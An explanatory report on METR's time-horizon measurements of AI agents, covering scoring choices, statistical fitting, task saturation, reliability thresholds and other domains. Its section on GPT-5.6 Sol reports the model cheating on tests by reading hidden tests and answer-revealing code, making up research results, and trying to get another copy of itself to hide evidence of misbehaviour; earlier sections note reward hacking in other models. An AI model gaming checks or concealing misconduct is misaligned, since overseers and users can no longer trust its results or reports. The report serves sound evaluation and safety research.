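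Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of o1's. An agent that can give up on a bad idea will do better at almost any long task, so at least this part of the improvement was probably not confined to METR's topics. The comparison isn't exact, because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

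The January revision of the suite gives some evidence that companies didn't fit their models to the particular tasks in the original suite. If they had, adding new tasks should have shortened the newer models' horizons, but the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. All the new tasks came from HCAST, however, so this doesn't rule out training on HCAST's topics in general.

Goel himself mentions that Claude Opus 4.5 still had low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours, and suggests that Anthropic may have been unwilling to train it on hacking. A company training its model to do well on METR's chart would be unlikely to neglect those tasks, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic, at least, was not deliberately gaming the measure.

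The 14 tasks could explain only part of the trend. The horizon on the original suite grew by nearly six doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the 14 tasks cover only two of them. To explain the other four, training would have to have inflated success on the shorter and longer tasks as well. Still, a model that passed all 14 purely because of targeted training could appear most of a year ahead of where it should be, which would badly distort comparisons between companies and estimates of the pace of progress in 2025.

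METR could test Goel's account more directly by writing tasks on subjects outside the HCAST list and timing people on them. If models did much worse on these than on HCAST tasks that take people equally long, and the gap was wider for newer models, that would be good evidence that training on METR's topics had steepened the trend.

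## GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how cheating was counted

A company's choice of training material can raise a model's time horizon before METR tests it, and the model can raise it further by cheating during the test. In June 2026, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that its 50% time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

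### METR's access and its three results

Before releasing Sol, OpenAI let METR test the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI supplied a guide to running Sol in its Codex harness and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR began running Sol on its suite of 228 tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol obtained information about the hidden tests in one task and source code that revealed the expected answer in another. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its simple ReAct harness, though its summary doesn't give the rate.

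METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures. It also calculated what the horizon would be under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At the pace METR had measured on the same suite since 2023, progress of that size would take about 20 months.

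METR calculates its confidence intervals after deciding how to score each run, so they don't reflect the disagreement over how to count cheating. The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that cheating counts as failure, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. When METR discarded the cheating runs instead, the upper limit was 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work, mostly because so little data remained.

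Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* uses the 11.3-hour figure to place Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos Preview. That ranking is doubtful because METR's estimates for those models, about 12 hours and at least 16 hours, fall well within Sol's interval.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible way to judge risk when a measurement fails, but it relies on the developer's own figures. Sol also can't count as new evidence for the trend, since METR used the trend to decide what was plausible.

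### Why a few results can move the horizon so far

If a model fails most of the longest tasks, its fitted curve falls to 50% within the range of task lengths it attempted, but if it passes most of them, the curve reaches 50% somewhere beyond the longest task in the suite. The estimate then depends on how the curve is extrapolated past the results.

Suppose a model attempts 20 one-hour tasks and 20 sixteen-hour tasks, once each, and passes 19 of the one-hour tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to the results gives these horizons:

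| Sixteen-hour tasks passed | Accuracy on all 40 tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 70% | 13 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 85% | 83 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 90% | 850 hours |

Passing 17 long tasks instead of 15 adds five percentage points to the accuracy score and makes the horizon ten times as long. Each extra success on a long task flattens the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a much longer task length. If the model passed 19 of the long tasks, it would do equally well at both lengths. The curve would be flat and never reach 50%, so the model would have no 50% horizon.

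METR's suite covers many more task lengths, but only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Re-scoring the runs on a few long tasks can therefore change the time horizon a great deal.

The three estimates for Sol differ much less when expressed as accuracy scores. On the simplified one-minute-to-16-hour suite used above to explain Goel's argument, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would score about 86%, assuming the average slope for METR's original tasks. A 71-hour horizon corresponds to about 96%, and a 270-hour horizon to about 99%. A reader who saw only the scores might think that the treatment of cheating made a large but plausible difference of 13 points.

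### How should a tester score a run that cheated?

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It cheats in six runs, succeeds without cheating in two, and fails without cheating in the other two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well in those six runs as in the other four. A model may be more likely to look for a loophole when it is stuck. If so, most of the discarded runs would otherwise have failed, and 50% is too high. But a model may instead take any shortcut it notices, even on tasks it could have done properly. In that case, discarding the runs removes probable successes, and 50% is too low.

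If a model cheats in every run of a task, discarding those runs removes the task from the calculation. This left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. If Sol cheated on them because they were the hardest, the remaining long tasks would be the easier ones, and the 71-hour estimate would be too high for that reason as well.

Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of useful work, because a program that only satisfies the scorer is useless to an employer. An employer would want METR's standard rule, and might care more about the cheating than about the horizon. OpenAI tested Sol on coding tasks taken from its employees' work. Transformer reports that in about one task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results.

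METR's standard rule may be too strict when time horizons are used to judge whether a model could be dangerous, which is another way METR uses them. Cheating on a run doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and someone worried about underestimating a model would want to know how high its horizon could plausibly be. The 11.3-hour figure isn't a safe lower limit either, because any cheating that METR failed to notice still counts as success.

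The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks, so that honest attempts replaced the disputed ones. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and harness prompts affects how often models cheat. But if METR changed the wording only for Sol, Sol's horizon would no longer be comparable with those of earlier models, so METR would have to retest some of them too. A normal evaluation already takes METR at least one to two weeks.

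### Cheating in METR's earlier tests

METR had been dealing with cheating for at least a year. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes increasingly clear cases in models from several developers. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it, so METR ruled out simple misunderstanding. METR had tested the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them resistant to cheating, but models still found loopholes.

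That summer, METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, mainly to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR judged this unlikely, but its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review also caught many cases of cheating.

In November 2025, the way cheating was counted still had little effect on time horizons. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, after re-scoring apparent successes as failures where the model had unambiguously cheated. Counting them as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes, about 40% more. Both figures fell within the confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR said the difference would not change its conclusions about risk. Leaving out seven faulty tasks had almost as large an effect, raising the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

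Seven months later, the same choice of rule changed Sol's estimate by a factor of 24. Sol cheated more than earlier models, but it also had a much longer horizon to begin with. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of under three hours, so the suite still had plenty of harder tasks that it failed without cheating, and these failures kept its estimate down. With Sol's horizon at 11 hours, few such tasks were left. The published figures don't show how much of the change came from each cause, but even a modest amount of cheating can have a large effect on the estimate for a model whose horizon is already close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

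### Are time horizons more vulnerable than accuracy scores?

Sol's results are a problem for Barnes's claim that long, realistic tasks are harder to game, because Sol cheated on several of METR's long tasks. The longest tasks affect a strong model's time horizon most, so cheating on them distorts the estimate most.

The way cheating is counted affects an accuracy score less than a time horizon, but a small distortion can still change which model ranks first when the best models score close together. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, against 88.0 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI led its announcement with this result. The article also notes that OpenAI admits in its documentation that Sol cheated on some tasks. There is no evidence that cheating raised the Terminal-Bench score,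 but a single point gained that way would have been enough to create the record.

METR's main advantage is that it can inspect what the model did. A full evaluation involves about a thousand runs, few enough for software to search them all and for people to read the suspicious ones. Readers learned that Sol's headline figure was unreliable because METR made these checks. If METR had accepted the scoring program's scores unchecked, it would have estimated a horizon of over 270 hours.

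This protection comes from having an outsider read the transcripts, and it would work equally well for a benchmark that reports percentages. But it is limited, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. However, it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

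Reading transcripts also catches cheating only if people can recognise it. METR finds it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, partly because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

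Apollo Research, which also tested Sol early, found that the model was much less likely than GPT-5.5 to remark that it was being tested, Transformer reports. Sol may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them and not said so. A fall in the detected cheating rate would be just as hard to interpret.

METR changed its tests in November 2026, when it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR's researchers score some of the work themselves, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should bring the 50% point back within the range of tasks that models have attempted, so a few disputed runs should matter less. They also give an agent more time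 to find loopholes. When a person grades the work, a model has no scoring program to exploit, but it could still submit work that looks better than it is, and grading by hand takes researchers far more time.

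## Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview at the end of the task suite

Both cheating and a shortage of hard tasks in its suite kept METR from measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon precisely. The shortage had been growing since February 2026, when METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

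Mythos Preview's interval lies entirely inside Opus 4.6's, so a reader can't tell from the intervals alone which model is better.

### Too few tasks that the models fail

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the suite has only five tasks that take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than about 30. One of the five is to fix the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip.

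When a benchmark saturates, accuracy scores level off, but time horizons become erratic. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Opus 4.6's original time horizon from 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

The corrected interval of 5 to 66 hours spans nearly four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace METR had measured since 2023. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee points out that this jump, which many people took as a sign that progress was speeding up, could be a statistical accident.

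The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals were too wide even for older models. GPT-4's interval overlaps substantially with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. The overlap overstates the problem a little, because comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, according to METR's Thomas Kwa. He still sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

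Before METR published anything on Mythos Preview, outsiders predicted the model's horizon from other evidence. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared the general capability scores of 19 models with their METR horizons and predicted 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, attributed a much bigger jump to Mythos, and predicted 87 hours. METR's "at least 16 hours" does not rule out either prediction, though 87 hours is above the top of its interval.

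METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that METR was already building longer tasks in November because the leading models could complete many of the existing ones. METR released the enlarged suite in late January 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes that suite as "nearly saturated".

Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take it on, since they might have to leave their jobs for weeks. METR published results on much longer tasks in November 2026, but the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the older suite.

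### How METR's choices change the estimate

Because so few long tasks constrain the curve, the fitting method matters more. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tried a range of alternative methods in a March 2026 note for METR.

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had included a small penalty on steep slopes and so made every curve slightly flatter than the data warranted. The flattening tends to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally lengthened the 80% horizons.

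The shape of the curve causes a similar distortion, which the correction didn't remove. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises each result by −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the curve gave to that result. The penalty for a failure is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and −ln 0.001, or 6.9, if it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon.

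Barry showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, leaving its results on long tasks unchanged. This could only make the model look more capable, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

He then fitted other curves that are less sensitive to such failures. One includes a 0.5% chance of failure even on the easiest task, and another has the same slope for all models. For recent models, these curves shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

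To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it from the rest. The common slope gave the best predictions. With that slope, the figures in his note give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar comparison in October 2026, and the common slope was more accurate than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures.

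Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January, the number of those tasks with measured human times fell from six to five. Barry estimates that 80% of the times from individual people are within a factor of three of the true task length, and that 80% of the estimated times are within a factor of four.

These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If METR lists a task at 20 hours, it is more likely to be an overestimated 10-hour task than an underestimated 40-hour task, because METR has made many more tasks of around 10 hours. As a check, Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, so a few large overestimates can't explain the long horizons.

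He also tried to estimate the combined effect of all the errors. Since he couldn't remove them, he added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. With three other curves, the same adjustment gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

The agreement is encouraging, but Barry warns against relying on these numbers. When he added as much error as he thinks the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the errors made little difference to the 50% horizons, so if his adjustment is roughly right, the errors have exaggerated the most recent growth.

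The table gives the size of each effect for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's correction of March 2026 | up to 20% shorter | generally longer |
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% shorter | up to 100% longer |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | little change |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | about 30% shorter (possibly 0–60%) | about 20% longer (possibly 0–50%) |

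Nearly all these changes shorten the 50% horizon, so seven or eight hours is probably a better guess for Opus 4.6 than 12. Excluding the public tasks too would lower it to just over five. All these values are within METR's published interval, and Barry still considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

### Four curves with the same past

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data to see whether growth in time horizons must be exponential.

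Moss fitted the horizons and their trend together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then draws a line through them. Moss used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions and gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. The model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four assumptions about how the AI models' ability grows over time. With a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. With a quadratic curve, growth accelerates. A power law can accelerate or slow down, depending on the data, and an S-curve eventually levels off.

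All four fit the existing results about equally well. The table shows the average dates at which each one reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Moss associates the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures group's forecast of fully automated coding.

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
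| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

If growth doesn't level off, the choice of curve moves the one-month date by less than a year and the 125-year date by about two and a half years. The ranges around these dates are wide, and Moss thinks they should be wider, because the model treats the human times as exact.

Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and still found little difference between the four curves. None of the curves fit the older models very well, because progress sped up around when the newer data begin.

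The results so far can't rule out a levelling-off either. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus compares people who extend METR's line indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in a few months and expects this to continue until college. The argument for acceleration is that a system that can do everything people can would have no limit on its horizon, so the doublings must eventually come faster. Kwa calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how much faster they would come. In the AI Futures group's model, changing only the assumption about how much faster they come can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

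All these forecasts also treat every doubling as an equal step, but Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings between about 2 and 30 minutes required much less improvement than later ones.

For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the common-slope curve, so their correction barely changes the estimates for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. It mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the present pattern to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. Between one week and one month, for example, there could be another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one, where progress would appear to stall.

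They also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale that isn't in hours. After rescaling these estimates to match METR's chart, they found them almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer than their own improved horizons were. METR's straight line may therefore be a good record of steadily growing ability, but the result weakens the claim that an hour means the same thing everywhere on the chart.

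### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus's main objection to the Mythos Preview result is that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and very low bar. He sees unreliability as the central weakness of generative AI, and a chart that requires success only half the time doesn't measure reliability. He also dismisses the worry that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and even more at 95%.

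Marcus is right that there is room for improvement. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, far below the longest tasks in the suite, and its fitted curve would give a 95% horizon of only about five minutes. A commenter on Marcus's post agreed that a 50% success rate would be disastrous if the work went straight to a customer, but added that it is very useful to a programmer who checks each result and discards the bad ones.

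The 80% horizon isn't a cleaner measurement than the 50% horizon, because METR reads both off the same two-parameter curve. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Either Opus 4.5 was no more reliable than those models on short tasks, or its curve was flatter because it succeeded on long tasks or failed a few trivial ones.

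Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve that could fit the top and bottom separately. METR didn't use one, partly because the 80% horizon was originally an afterthought and partly because METR has too few tasks to estimate many more parameters.

Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons were also about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of passing an easy one-hour task, 80% for an average one and 35% for a hard one. If these are equally common, it passes about 71% of one-hour tasks overall. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, so the model's 80% horizon must be under an hour. The two effects cancel out when the chance of passing an average task is 50%.

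METR fits its curve to every task of each length, easy and hard, so the curve already reflects differences in difficulty. Kwa and Barry pointed this out in replies to Moss, who had thought that METR's horizons applied only to tasks of average difficulty. Moss conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

The estimates remained far apart. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss's calculation for all tasks gave about five minutes. Barry's own Bayesian model used the same definition of 80% success and gave horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss said that results at 80% still depend heavily on prior assumptions, which seems fair, given that two similar analyses differ by more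 than a factor of ten.

### Are people 50% reliable?

Marcus thinks a 50% threshold makes the models look better than they are. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that any fixed threshold makes them look worse than they are compared with people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The curve fitted to the attempts of the people METR timed puts their chance of success at 22% on a 16-hour task and 3% on a one-month task. The post questions why an AI should need to reach 50% or 80% on such tasks to count as human-level.

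The post proposes a different measure, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human participants. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. The proposed measure doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months.

The measure comes from the point where two fitted curves cross. Each curve has the form

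log-odds of success = a − b log₂ t

where *t* is the task length, *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *b* is the rate at which they fall with each doubling of length. Setting the two curves equal gives

log₂ t = (a_model − a_people) / (b_model − b_people)

If the two slopes are almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and the crossing point becomes very large. The slope was 0.38 for people and 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave a crossing point of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, which gave a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

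The author warns against taking this figure literally. If people had a 50% chance of success on 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes. Since METR's participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, nobody knows which success rate is closer to what motivated professionals could achieve. The post is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show when AI will match people, but METR's data on human reliability are too poor for the proposed measure to show it either.

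### Does the risk of failure grow during a task?

A firm that needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time can't get the 99% time horizon from METR's data, as Kwa has explained, but it could try to calculate one from a theory of how agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple theory, that an agent might have the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive atom's chance of surviving halves with each half-life.

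In 2026 Ord changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that several researchers had found that a curve with a declining risk fitted the data better. One of them, Fergus Hamilton, estimated a shape parameter of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. A value of 1 means the risk is constant, and lower values mean it declines.

These theories make very different predictions at high reliability. The table shows the 99% horizon that each would imply for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, such as Opus 4.6.

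| Assumed curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant risk | 10 minutes |
| Hamilton's curve, with a shape of 0.9 | 6.5 minutes |
| Hamilton's curve, with a shape of 0.6 | 37 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve for Opus 4.6 | 19 seconds |

The highest value is more than 30 times the lowest, or about five doublings. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If they do, the date at which agents could do one-hour tasks with 99% reliability would shift by nearly two years depending on the choice of curve. Zhao cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar that also concludes that which theory is right barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

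Zhao argues that the success curve can't show which theory is right, because a mixture of hard and easy tasks can look like a declining risk. Suppose an agent has a constant 50% risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a constant 5% risk on the other half. It completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, so the risk in the first hour seems to be 27.5%. By the tenth hour, it has almost certainly failed any given hard task, so nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy ones. The risk now seems to be about 5% per hour, though it hasn't changed in any task.

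Zhao proves that a curve like METR's could come from constant, declining or rising risks whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs of the same task also provide evidence on whether the risk of failure rises during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a comparable two-hour task, so an agent should succeed in both short runs as often as in the long one. If the risk rises, two short runs are safer than one long run. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated how much METR's horizons shrink if an agent has to succeed four times out of four. A constant risk would shorten them by a factor of four. They shortened by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, which in Zhao's model points to a rising risk.

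Zhao's analysis of METR's runs found no evidence that the risk declines. In METR's original data, all five leading models showed signs of a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the data from the enlarged suite, nine of ten leading models showed signs of a rising risk when Zhao included all tasks with at least two runs, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

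The statistics also can't show why the risk would rise. Mistakes might accumulate as an agent works, or tasks might become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on one task cut off at several points, so that length changes while the task stays the same. Testers could also insert errors to see how often the agents recover.

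## Time horizons in other kinds of work, and in tasks that need judgment

METR's chart covers mostly software tasks, so using it to measure AI progress in general assumes that other kinds of work would show similar results. METR examined this assumption in July 2025 in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* and found that it held up well in some fields and failed badly in others.

### Mathematics, computer use and driving

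METR used published results from benchmarks in several fields, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA), contest mathematics, programming contests (LiveCodeBench), and computer tasks that an agent does by looking at a screen and clicking (OSWorld and WebArena). It also looked at questions about videos and at Tesla's driving software.

METR relied on whatever information about human times it could find, which was often cruder than the timings for its own tasks. Where it lacked results for individual problems, it estimated the horizon from overall accuracy. It therefore treats the result for any one benchmark as noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

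In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of mid-2025 had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. OpenAI's o3 had a similar horizon of about an hour and a half on METR's own software tasks, so software was not an outlier. But in visual computer use, such as clicking through menus, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in programming.

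A gap of that size is five to seven doublings, or three to four years of progress at a doubling every seven months. The computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the software ones, so the models were far behind in this field but still improving. Poor perception was part of the problem. A model that misjudges where a button is will fail a 30-second task for reasons that have little to do with the task's length.

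Driving was different in pace as well as level. Tesla's software managed only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

A time horizon therefore means very little unless the field is specified. In 2025, a firm that used METR's chart to estimate the length of form-filling tasks AI could automate would have been wrong by a factor of at least 40. The pace of improvement was much more similar across fields, at least for tasks that people do at a computer.

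### Answering without written reasoning

A model's time horizon can depend as much on the test conditions as on the field of work. Safety researchers want to know how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because people can't monitor reasoning that isn't written down.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the team behind *Think Fast*, measures the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without chain-of-thought reasoning. The team used 37 benchmarks, most needing only a one-word or one-number answer. It instructed Astra to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and Astra complied, using no hidden reasoning.

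The team estimates that Astra's 50% horizon under these conditions is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks. The same team had estimated about 3 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, it had predicted that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

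The estimate of Astra's time horizon is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer benchmarks gives two and a half hours, but the uncertainty range has almost no upper limit. The team therefore added hypothetical longer benchmarks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. The table shows how the estimate depends on the number added, if the shortest takes people four hours.

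| Invented benchmarks | 50% horizon (median of resamples) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| 1 | 1.2 hours | 9.9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| 10 | 24 minutes | 8.4 minutes to 1.2 hours |
| 20 | 19 minutes | 7.5 to 47 minutes |

A reader objected that the invented zeros, rather than any measurement, lower the estimate. The team replied that the curve is not very informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra fails some short puzzles, so it would surely fail very long ones. That is reasonable, but the narrow intervals at the bottom of the table come mostly from this assumption. A suite with real four-hour problems would settle the question.

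Under one set of conditions, Astra's time horizon varied by a factor of about 600 across the individual benchmarks for which the team could fit a usable curve. It ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions.

The median of these horizons was only 2 to 3 minutes, which shows no gain over GPT-5.5, but it misses much of Astra's progress because it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. On ARC-AGI-2, accuracy without reasoning rose from 1% to 55%.

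Even irrelevant text can change a model's accuracy. When the team added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%, presumably because the extra text let the model do more computation before it had to answer.

### METR's November update

Astra can do far longer tasks when it can reason in writing, use tools and take time to work. The older task suite no longer had enough hard tasks to measure such models. On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new suite with much longer tasks.

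*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

That pace would multiply horizons by ten each year. METR's January estimate for models since 2023, about 4.3 months, would multiply them by seven.

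A rough comparison with the older suite gives a similar doubling time. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a 40-hour week in September from there takes 1.7 doublings, or about four months per doubling. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really seven and a half hours, as some of Alexander Barry's adjustments suggest, the doubling time was about 2.9 months. Two points from different suites can't establish a trend, but both estimates are roughly consistent with 3.6 months.

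Human times are still a weak point, because METR had timed people on few of the longest tasks in its older suite, and tasks of a week or more are even harder to time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in these times matter. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis, whose code was written almost entirely by AI, allowed for the small number of attempts, the people who failed, and the tasks for which METR had only an estimate.

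The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size applied to the new tasks, an estimated horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

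METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than an average professional. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth in horizons would be faster than METR measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias but has asked METR for the necessary data.

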